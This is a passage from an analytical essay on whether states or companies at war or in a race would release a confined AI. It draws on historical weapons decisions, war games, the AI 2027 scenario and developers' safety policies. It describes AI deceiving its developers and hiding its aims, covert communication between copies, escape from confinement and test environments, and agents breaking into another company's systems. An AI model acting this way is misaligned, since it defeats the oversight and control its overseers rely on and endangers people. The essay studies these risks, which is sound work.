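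These later findings need a new experiment to confirm them. Also, the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a released AI could harm everyone. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that leaders would respond to the size of the risk as precisely as the models assume. A report that the enemy had just loosened its own AI's limits might influence them more than a new estimate of the danger.

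### Counting the holders

A war may involve more than two groups with powerful AIs, and groups outside it may have them too. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5% chance of releasing its AI in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody releases one in three years is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. The chance of at least one release is therefore about 54%, compared with about 14% for any single group. With ten groups, the chance of at least one release would be about 79%.

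In a war, the same events would push several groups towards a release at once, so their decisions would not be independent. If there is a 10% chance each year of a war involving all five groups, and each group has a 41% chance of releasing its AI in a year of war and a 1% chance in a year of peace, then each group's average is still 5% a year. But the chance of at least one release in three years falls from 54% to about 36%, because the releases tend to come together. In a year of war, however, the chance of at least one release is 93%, and on average two of the five groups would release their AIs. An assessor who knows only the 5% average could badly underestimate the danger once a war has begun.

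Fear can also raise the average yearly chance of release. If each group's chance rose from 5% to 8% because it expected the others to release their AIs, the chance of at least one release in three years would be 71%, again assuming independence. A false report of a release could have much the same effect as a real one. But fear could also lower the chance, because a group might hold back if it believed its own release would set off several others.

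Even if every group is careful and wishes the others well, a mistaken release becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. Bostrom and his colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides based on their own estimate of whether it would do good. The action then happens if just the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, and that person's estimate is likely to be too high.

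For example, suppose that a release would do harm, and that each group estimates the release's value with some random error. If each group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release worthwhile, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five groups will think so, even if none of them is reckless or desperate. The same problem arises within a single government with the three officials who could each order a release alone.

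Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Someone who finds he is the only one in favour should suspect he has made a mistake, since the others could have acted and didn't. This is good advice for scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, but it is less persuasive in a war, because if the other four groups are not losing, their restraint may show only that they have no need to release an AI. The leaders of a losing state would quickly point this out. They should pay more attention if another group in equally serious trouble has decided against releasing one.

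### Stolen and published model weights

The number of holders can rise suddenly if someone steals or publishes an AI's model weights. Katzke and Futerman think a capable state might steal them despite strict security, for instance by bribing or blackmailing staff. They note that the Soviet Union obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project.

They think stronger security also has drawbacks. Isolated computers and constant surveillance are expensive and may drive away talented people, and putting everything in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. They also see a deeper problem for the country in the lead. Rivals who can steal its work can keep pace with it, but preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack before it finishes.

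A thief is likely to be less careful with the AI than its owner. The thief may get the weights without the test results that made the owner confine the AI, and it won't have the staff who understood those results. It probably stole the AI because it was behind, which also makes it more likely to take risks.

Theft also affects whether the enemy's threat to answer a release with its own is believable. The earlier payoffs were for two different AIs that failed independently, which gave a 49% chance that both stayed under control. If the enemy has stolen a copy of the owner's AI, both copies probably have the same flaws. In the extreme case, either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that both stay under control rises to 70%. If the owner released its AI, the enemy would then get about 0.53 by answering and 0.35 by holding back, so it would almost certainly answer. But an answer would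 do less to deter the owner, because a release by both sides would now be worth 0.53 to the owner as well. The owner would hold back only if it thought an answer was at least 80% likely, compared with 42% before.

Publishing the weights has a larger effect than theft because nobody needs a spy to get them, and the publisher can't take them back. Computing power still limits who could run a very capable AI. Even so, if 50 groups had enough of it and each had only a 1% chance a year of letting the AI act freely, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would do so within three years.

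Each of those groups would have less to gain, since an AI that its rivals also have is unlikely to give it a decisive advantage. This should lower the yearly chance of release for groups that want to win something, but not for those that act out of curiosity or conviction. Some groups might never confine their copies. Strictly speaking, they would not have released a confined AI, but an assessor still has to count them because the danger is the same.

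## Checking the result against past wars and war games

The release inequality predicts that a group will use a dangerous weapon it has held back if it expects to lose, dreads losing and thinks the weapon would work. As far as anyone knows, no group has faced that choice with a powerful AI while losing a war, so the nearest evidence comes from other weapons. A handful of famous cases can't show how often groups under pressure use such weapons. They are more useful for learning why leaders used them or held back, and whether the same reasons would sway the owner of an AI.

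### Chlorine at Ypres, 1915

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders and let more than 150 tonnes of chlorine drift over the French lines. Germany had accepted international bans on poison weapons and on shells that spread suffocating gas, and it could claim that cylinders were legal only on a technicality. Germany wasn't losing the war, but its offensive in the west had stalled, its army was short of shells, and the chief of the General Staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted a way through the trenches.

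At least one senior commander, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led a neighbouring army, foresaw retaliation. He wrote in his diary that the enemy would copy the use of gas and could use it far more often, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after the German attack at Ypres. The Ypres attack opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but Falkenhayn had regarded it as a trial and had too few reserves ready to exploit it.

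A stalemate was enough for Germany to use chlorine at Ypres, so a release might need less pressure than the opening case assumes. Germany could also try the gas on one sector and stop if it went badly. The owner of an AI might find a limited trial just as easy to approve, but would learn less from it, because a misaligned AI, unlike chlorine, might behave differently in a trial than in a campaign.

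### The U-boat decision of 1917

The closest historical match is Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany had loosened and tightened its limits on submarines several times in 1915 and 1916, as the United States protested against sinkings like that of the *Lusitania*. In May 1916 it agreed once more to stop and search merchant ships before sinking them. On 9 January 1917 its leaders decided to lift the limits from 1 February, although they expected this to bring the United States into the war.

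The evidence on what they knew is unusually good. In *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, Gay (2026) collects a 1920 German parliamentary report and the memoirs of several people involved, but warns that they all wrote after the defeat and may have distorted the record. The calculation behind the decision also survives, in a document that Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent to the army's commander, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, on 22 December.

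Holtzendorff reckoned that about 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied, roughly 3 million of it neutral. Without limits, submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships. With limits, they would sink 400,000 tons a month. His figures give these losses after five months:

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
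| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons | None |
| Share of Britain's supply shipping | 39% | Between 18% and 19% |

A poor world harvest would also force Britain to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff declared that Britain would have to sue for peace within five months, which the historian Holger Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, describes as a promise of success by slide rule. Holtzendorff took the danger of war with America seriously, but thought that American troops would lack the ships to cross the Atlantic and that American money could not replace sunken ships.

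For several months the submarines sank as much as the navy had promised or more, according to Gay. But Britain rationed food, sent its merchant ships in escorted convoys and did not sue for peace. The United States declared war in April 1917, and Germany lost the following year. The navy had predicted its own results fairly well but misjudged how Britain would respond. The owner of an AI could make the same mistake. Its engineers might correctly predict how many enemy drones the AI would shoot down, but its leaders might wrongly expect that to end the war.

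Germany's leaders had good reasons to doubt the forecast. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, recalls in his memoirs that the navy had promised British concessions within six weeks in 1915 and within six months in 1916. The Spectator (1917) reported that Karl Helfferich, then the treasury secretary, secretly warned him in February 1916 that the navy had not proved its assumption and that a new campaign might hurt Germany more than England. The chancellor persuaded the Kaiser to hold back the campaign that spring.

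By January 1917 Germany had many more submarines, but the way it made the decision had also changed. Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, had taken over the army in August 1916 and were hugely popular. In October the Centre Party, whose votes the chancellor needed, announced that it would support an unrestricted campaign as soon as the two generals asked for one. On 8 January the military leaders agreed to go ahead and to have the chancellor replaced if he refused. He arrived the next morning to find the matter settled, and did not oppose it.

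Bethmann gives several reasons for yielding. Germany was running short of men, and the navy would not vouch for success if the campaign started after 1 February, so postponing it seemed the same as giving it up. He could not prove that it would fail or offer another way to end the war. He thought resigning would change nothing because the generals would easily find another chancellor. An official reluctant to release an AI could be in the same position, because his low tolerance for risk limits what the government does only if the others can't replace him.

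The leaders may also have been wrong about their prospects without the campaign. The 1920 report concludes that peace talks had been possible. President Woodrow Wilson was trying to arrange them, and Britain was in financial trouble after the Federal Reserve Board warned American banks against buying more British securities. Helfferich disagreed, arguing that only a broken Germany could have accepted the enemy's terms. But a revolution overthrew the Russian tsar in March, and Ludendorff later suggested that he would have voted differently if the chancellor had raised the prospect of such a collapse. In the release inequality, the leaders probably overestimated q, the chance of defeat if they held back. Losing leaders are likely to make this mistake because they can list the ways they expect to lose but not the lucky events that might save them.

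The decision also proved hard to reverse. A message from Washington in late January showed that Wilson was about to make another attempt at peace. Some submarines had already sailed, and the chancellor was told that the navy could not call them back. According to the 1920 report, this claim was doubtful, but it made no difference because by then nobody had the power to stop the campaign. Similarly, a government could have a working off switch for an AI but nobody able to order its use.

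Goemans and Fey count Germany's 1917 decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare as partly a gamble for resurrection, and it mostly fits the prediction. The main difference is that a submarine can't turn on its owner. Germany risked bringing America into the war, which was a familiar kind of danger, and its leaders expected American entry to come too late to matter. An AI's owner might similarly plan to win the war first and deal with the AI afterwards. This would be a worse plan than Germany's, because an AI that had just defeated the enemy would probably be strong enough to resist its owner too.

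### The nerve agents Germany did not use

By 1945 Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than chlorine. The Allies had nothing comparable. Hitler never ordered his forces to use tabun, even as they were collapsing before his suicide on 30 April. Few leaders have had less to lose, so the case counts against a simple version of the prediction.

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason, at least until the last months of the war, that Germany did not use gas weapons. Winston Churchill publicly threatened in 1942 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies probably knew about tabun too. At the Nuremberg trials, the armaments minister Albert Speer testified that Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley favoured using gas, but that sensible officers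 thought it insane because Allied bombers could reach Germany's unprotected cities. Speer was on trial for his life, so there is reason for some caution about his account of who resisted.

The threat to German cities explains less about why Germany did not use gas in the final weeks of the war, since in March 1945 Hitler himself ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations. By then the air force could barely deliver the gas, and it was doubtful that gas could stop armies advancing from both sides. Many people would also have had to obey an order to use it. Releasing an AI might take only a few engineers and a cable to the military networks, so reluctant subordinates and a lack of aircraft would restrain its owner less.

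A leader who thought a released AI would give him a decisive advantage would not expect the enemy to be able to retaliate, so the fear that probably restrained Hitler would not restrain him. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces can survive even a superintelligence, the leader would be wrong, but his belief would still affect his decision. The AI itself is also a danger to its owner, whether or not the enemy survives. That danger could restrain leaders as the threat of gas attacks on German cities did, but only if they believe in it. That may be harder for them than it was for Hitler, who had seen what gas did in the First World War.

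### Nuclear powers that accepted defeat

The United States withdrew its troops from Vietnam in 1973, and its ally South Vietnam fell two years later. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, and the United States left it in 2021. Neither country used nuclear weapons in these wars, even though their opponents had none. In early 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, William Westmoreland, had his staff plan to move nuclear weapons into the country in case his troops faced defeat at Khe Sanh. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the planning.

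Fear of retaliation can explain only part of this restraint. China and the Soviet Union might have retaliated on North Vietnam's behalf, but the risk of retaliation was much lower in Afghanistan in 2021. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against guerrillas hiding among civilians, and using them would have appalled allies. Since 1945, a strong norm has developed against using nuclear weapons at all, which makes even a small strike politically damaging.

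But these defeats were bearable, because no enemy army was approaching Washington or Moscow. Suppose a government had a 90% chance of losing such a war, rated life after defeat at 0.95, and expected no catastrophe from its rival. Under the release inequality, it would accept at most a 4.5% risk of catastrophe. These cases fit the prediction but hardly test it, because no nuclear-armed state has lost its capital to an invader.

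Israel may have come closest to such a test in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked and Israeli defences seemed close to collapse. By some accounts, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing nuclear weapons and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. These accounts depend on later recollections, and Israel's position improved within days, so nobody knows what Meir would have done if the defences had collapsed.

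A norm against releasing AI would be harder to establish than the norm against using nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so everyone can tell when a state has broken the norm. But an owner can free an AI by changing a few permissions, and may not be sure at what point looser restrictions amount to release. The nuclear norm also developed after people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the first demonstration of what a released AI can do might come too late for a norm to help.

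### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

One wartime decision involved a possible danger to everyone, including those who made it. In the summer of 1942, American physicists who feared that Germany was ahead of them met at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the physics and soon concluded that this would not happen. A fuller analysis by Teller and two colleagues in 1946 found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. According to TIME, Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

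Arthur Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery to a chance of ending mankind comes from his 1956 memoir, written long after the event. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing him, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later objected that the calculations had never produced such a probability. The figure probably reflects what Compton, or Buck, thought reasonable in the 1950s, and is weak evidence that the project had such a limit in 1942.

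Taken at face value, Compton's limit is very strict. If he had thought Germany had a 50% chance of getting the bomb first, keeping to the limit would have meant regarding a Nazi victory as only six millionths as bad as the end of the world. By contrast, the leaders in the opening case would accept a 44% risk. But nobody found out whether Compton would have kept to his limit, because the calculated danger was practically zero.

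The physicists could also answer their question from known physics, with a few weeks of calculation and without delaying the bomb. An AI's owner has no comparable way to calculate whether it is misaligned, and tests take time that a losing state may not have. The episode shows that people in a race will check for a danger to everyone when checking barely slows them down. It doesn't show what they would do if they found a 10% chance of catastrophe. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the first test, in July 1945, so there was no longer a rival bomb to fear.

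### Games about a race to advanced AI

There is no historical case of a group releasing an AI it distrusted, so researchers have used games to study similar decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It may keep its choices secret. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

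In "quite a few" games, the team in second place, usually a government acting with a company from its own country, attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a typical case, China and Tencent launched a cyber operation against Alphabet to halt its research or steal the result. Some conflicts became military, and a few escalated to nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the second-place team felt justified because, without an agreement protecting its independence, it saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

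These were *preventive attacks*, made to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Most were not releases, since the attacking team often had no comparable AI to release. But they support the broader prediction that groups take large risks when they expect to lose. They also suggest that the owner in the opening case could instead attack the enemy's AI before the enemy can use it. An assessor who counts only releases could underestimate how dangerous a losing side is.

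The leading teams' choices resemble a release more closely. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some teams had paused earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Players seem to have found it easier to delay building such a system than to leave a finished one unused, and the owner of a confined AI already has a finished one.

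If 40 teams had the choice, decided independently, and none waited, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar teams would wait. But that figure applies only to players of this game, and the design may have encouraged them to deploy. The rules reward winning, a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and no real people die if the dice go badly. The rules also make AI progress fast so that players experience how quickly events could move.

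The study also depends heavily on the people who ran the games. The three facilitators helped design *Intelligence Rising*, decided the results of many actions and then wrote the paper from their own recollections. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give no exact count of the attacks. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players' refusal to wait is more striking because they know the dangers, but they may have been acting out the recklessness they expected from real executives.

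### Exercises with officials

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a similar choice in a later session in Paris, whose 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. One team then deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity. TIME notes that the rules build in the organisers' belief that AI progress will be fast and dangerous, so the ending is weak evidence of what a real AI would do. The players' decision to deploy is more useful evidence, but it is a single case.

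Serving American officials have also run exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended. Still, the US government had rehearsed a race with China several years before it expected to face the decision.

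RAND runs shorter games in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 sessions of about two hours each, based on nine crises, with policymakers among the players. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four sessions in which players recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. Both games begin after the harm has started. They can show how officials would cope with a dangerous AI or its products, but the players don't have to decide whether to free an AI that might save them from defeat.

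### The choice in *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and working towards goals of its own, but they can't prove it. A whistleblower leaks their findings to the press. A Chinese company is about two months behind, so OpenBrain could lose its lead if it paused. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the AI.

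The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Engineers make quick changes and the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 has only become better at hiding its aims. It designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The government gives this successor more and more authority over the economy and the military, largely because China is doing the same with its own AI, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 8 to 2 to slow down. Researchers cut off the hidden communication between copies of Agent-4, catch it lying and shut it down. They then build safer models, while the government keeps the American lead by combining the computers of several companies.

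OpenBrain is ahead and nobody is invading its country, so the scenario describes a release driven by fear of losing a lead, under much less pressure than in the opening case. The committee's first decision only leaves the AI's existing freedoms in place. Larger releases come later, when the AI has been useful for months and its successor seems trustworthy. If this is realistic, an assessor should watch decisions to keep using a suspect AI as closely as decisions to lift its limits.

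The slower ending shows that a side can stop without losing, but the ending depends on favourable conditions. The government can quickly take computing power from other companies, and the researchers find proof of deception before the rival catches up. The state in the opening case might have no spare computers and only a few weeks. Agent-4 also fails to prevent its own shutdown, but a more capable AI might succeed.

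### Using invented evidence

A scenario can show that a sequence of decisions makes sense and that no step requires the leaders to be stupid, but it can't show how likely the sequence is. A detailed scenario often feels more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

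One advantage of games is that the players can surprise the author. The rules made attacks by teams in second place possible, but the players chose to make them. However, players don't face the same dangers as a real leader, who may be executed if defeated and may have to give an order that kills people he knows. It is hard to say whether real fear would make leaders more cautious or more desperate, so even a very consistent result in a game is weak evidence of how often a real owner would release its AI.

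Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable than the results of any one version. An organiser could have 40 groups of experienced officials play the opening case, with the enemy offering the leaders safe exile in a randomly chosen half of the games. If 16 of the 20 groups without the offer released the AI and only 8 of the 20 with it did, the difference would be some evidence that a credible offer of exile makes a release less likely, although neither rate would be a good forecast for a real war.

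## Checking the result against what AI developers and governments have done

The companies that build advanced AI already hold systems they don't fully trust, and they fear that rivals will overtake them. They publish rules about when they would slow down, and in 2026 some had to decide whether to keep training models that had broken out of test environments. Unlike players in a game, they were making decisions about real systems with a great deal of money at stake. But no developer has had to decide with an enemy army approaching, so the pressure was much weaker than in the opening case.

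### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the May 2025 version, it promised stronger protections against theft and misuse, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that passed certain thresholds of dangerous ability. If it couldn't protect a model well enough, even by temporary means, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It also promised not to train anything equally capable until the weights were secure: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

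That sentence made no exception for competition, but a footnote elsewhere in the policy did. If another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how large that risk was and make the case to the US government for regulation.

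Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and brought the footnote's reasoning into the main text. Anthropic explains the change by a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists recommendations for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

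It still promises to delay in some situations, which an appendix sets out. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
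| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the model is safe | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and may be careless | No promise to delay |

The leaders in the opening case are in the last situation. Both promises also depend on evidence about competitors, so neither binds a developer that can't find out what a rival is doing. Enemies in a war hide their work, so a government that adopted the same rule would rarely have to wait.

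Critics objected to the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised it as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The appendix is weaker than that summary suggests, because the first promise can lapse once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if no one else has released anything.

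The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. But he accepts that the company had let people think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. A government that had promised itself never to release its AI could presumably reverse the promise just as quickly.

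### How good the argument about careless rivals is

The release inequality shows how much difference Anthropic's argument makes. Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that a rival will take the lead if it pauses, and would rate a future led by a careful rival at 0.95. It should accept at most a 2.5% risk of catastrophe from going ahead. If it instead expects the rival to be careless, with a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the most it should accept rises to about 7%, nearly three times as much.

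That is still less than the rival's own 10%. So a developer that cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe can use this argument only if it really is safer than the rival it fears. But every developer can believe this about itself, and so can every government. The leaders of the losing state could easily persuade themselves that their engineers were more careful than the enemy's.

The strength of the footnote's argument, that one more unsafe model adds little risk, depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with equally poor safeguards may not make an attack much more likely. But if two AIs each have an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second AI nearly doubles the risk. This makes the argument a poor one for releasing a confined AI.

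Anthropic wrote in February that no developer had yet had to choose between pausing and being left behind by careless rivals, but that such a choice looked likely enough to prepare for. It loosened its promise because it expected this pressure, which supports the prediction that fear of falling behind can be enough. But the company changed only a promise about future models, and no existing AI gained new access or authority on 24 February.

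### Thresholds that move

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige it to take very costly measures or even to pause. Any owner whose rules tie confinement to a test result could have the same incentive. Officials who want to use the AI will prefer a test that it can pass, or will put off testing it.

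On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully do the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

By July Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times. The 8 July version clarifies the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the new wording, AI tools that double the speed of research do not pass the threshold if good ideas also become harder to find, so that progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. That is fair, but a model could now do a large part of the company's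 research without passing the threshold.

Only some of the revisions loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its outside trust the power to approve the reviewers of its risk reports. In July, it replaced its promise to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. In a separate revision at the start of April, Anthropic had clarified that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and in the July version it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. An assessor who looked only for the word "pause" would miss most of these changes. It is more useful to ask, after each revision, which real system would no longer be covered by a limit that used to apply to it.

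### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its second version, published in April 2025, added a clause on competition. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Critics objected at once, Fortune (2025) reported.

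OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one way, because it requires that a rival has already released something, not just that one may soon do so. The clause also seems to set a minimum level of protection, if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. But that minimum then depends on the safeguards of the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and still be more protective. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent this.

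Two companies that both followed such a clause could not push each other's safety standards down, since each would have to keep its standards above the other's. A third company without such a rule could cause both to lower theirs. In a war, the enemy is in the position of that third company. A government would have to rely on intelligence reports to know what the enemy had released, and a false report could meet the clause's first condition as easily as a true one.

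The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### Trump's case against slowing down

The US government has cited competition with China as a reason to avoid even mild controls. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes an executive order that would have set up a voluntary review of advanced models by federal agencies before release. President Trump was due to issue the order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it at the last moment, telling reporters that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models 30 days before release.

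In March the White House had already urged Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator, and to stop states from passing laws that conflicted with a strategy for "global AI dominance". The federal centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson notes is less than a leading company pays one senior researcher.

Trump repeated the argument in September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, quotes his version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

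This fits poorly with the models of AI races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leading team be more careful, but Trump gave the American lead as a reason to be less careful. He may think the lead is fragile. He may also think the danger is close to zero, in which case even a small chance of losing the lead would justify going ahead. The second explanation would matter more for the opening case, because a leader who puts p near zero will release an AI under very little pressure.

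Fear of China is also hard to separate from business interests. Ferguson mentions Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that rules on AI would help China gain superiority. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The fund's backers and Zuckerberg may sincerely believe these arguments, but they would also profit if the government accepted them. A president deciding whether to release a confined AI would probably hear the same argument from the company that built it.

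The public is more cautious. In a poll that Ferguson cites, 76% of Americans and almost 80% of Trump voters thought AI needed regulation. So the gap between a leader's tolerance for risk and his people's already exists in peacetime, when the leader's life is not under threat. But the May order was about checking commercial products before release. It is evidence that a government will give up precautions to protect a lead, but much weaker evidence that it would free an AI it believed to be dangerous.

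### Whether China is racing

Trump assumes that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. Rendall and his colleagues doubt this. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and advise the United States not to provoke a race. Like the companies on the other side, they aren't neutral, since two of the three had already argued against racing in an earlier paper.

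Ferguson takes the opposite view. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. In June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers. Aschenbrenner also treats China as a determined competitor.

These views conflict less than they seem to. China could compete hard to sell AI models, make chips and automate factories without trying to build a superintelligence, and American observers who see that competition may assume it is trying to build one. It would be evidence of such an attempt if, for example, the government gathered the country's best chips and researchers into one secret project, or its leading companies suddenly stopped publishing their work. President Xi's reported agreement with Trump in November that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions fits the view that China's leaders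 want to keep AI under control, but it doesn't show what they would do if they thought the United States was about to win.

The answer could decide whether the United States goes ahead. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States saw a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China would build one if it held back, so it went ahead. If Rendall and his colleagues are right, the chance that China would build one might be 5%. The United States should then hold back, even if it feared Chinese dominance as much as losing control. The decision changes at 10%, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows enough to say confidently whether the true figure is above or below that.

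China's aims could also change within months if its leaders concluded that the Americans were racing. An American president who mistakenly believed that China was racing, and acted on that belief, could therefore cause China to start.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence of restraint comes from August and September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early signs that the cyberattack abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerous enough to reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale.

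OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for public use. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Right after the July incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research computers, then decided job by job which work could restart. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August. The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

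OpenAI also tightened the limits on the models that remained in use. Programs written by an AI had to run in stronger isolation. Automatic monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above a certain level of ability used tools. Before July, the monitors had covered only the work that OpenAI thought riskiest. If they raise a serious alarm, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

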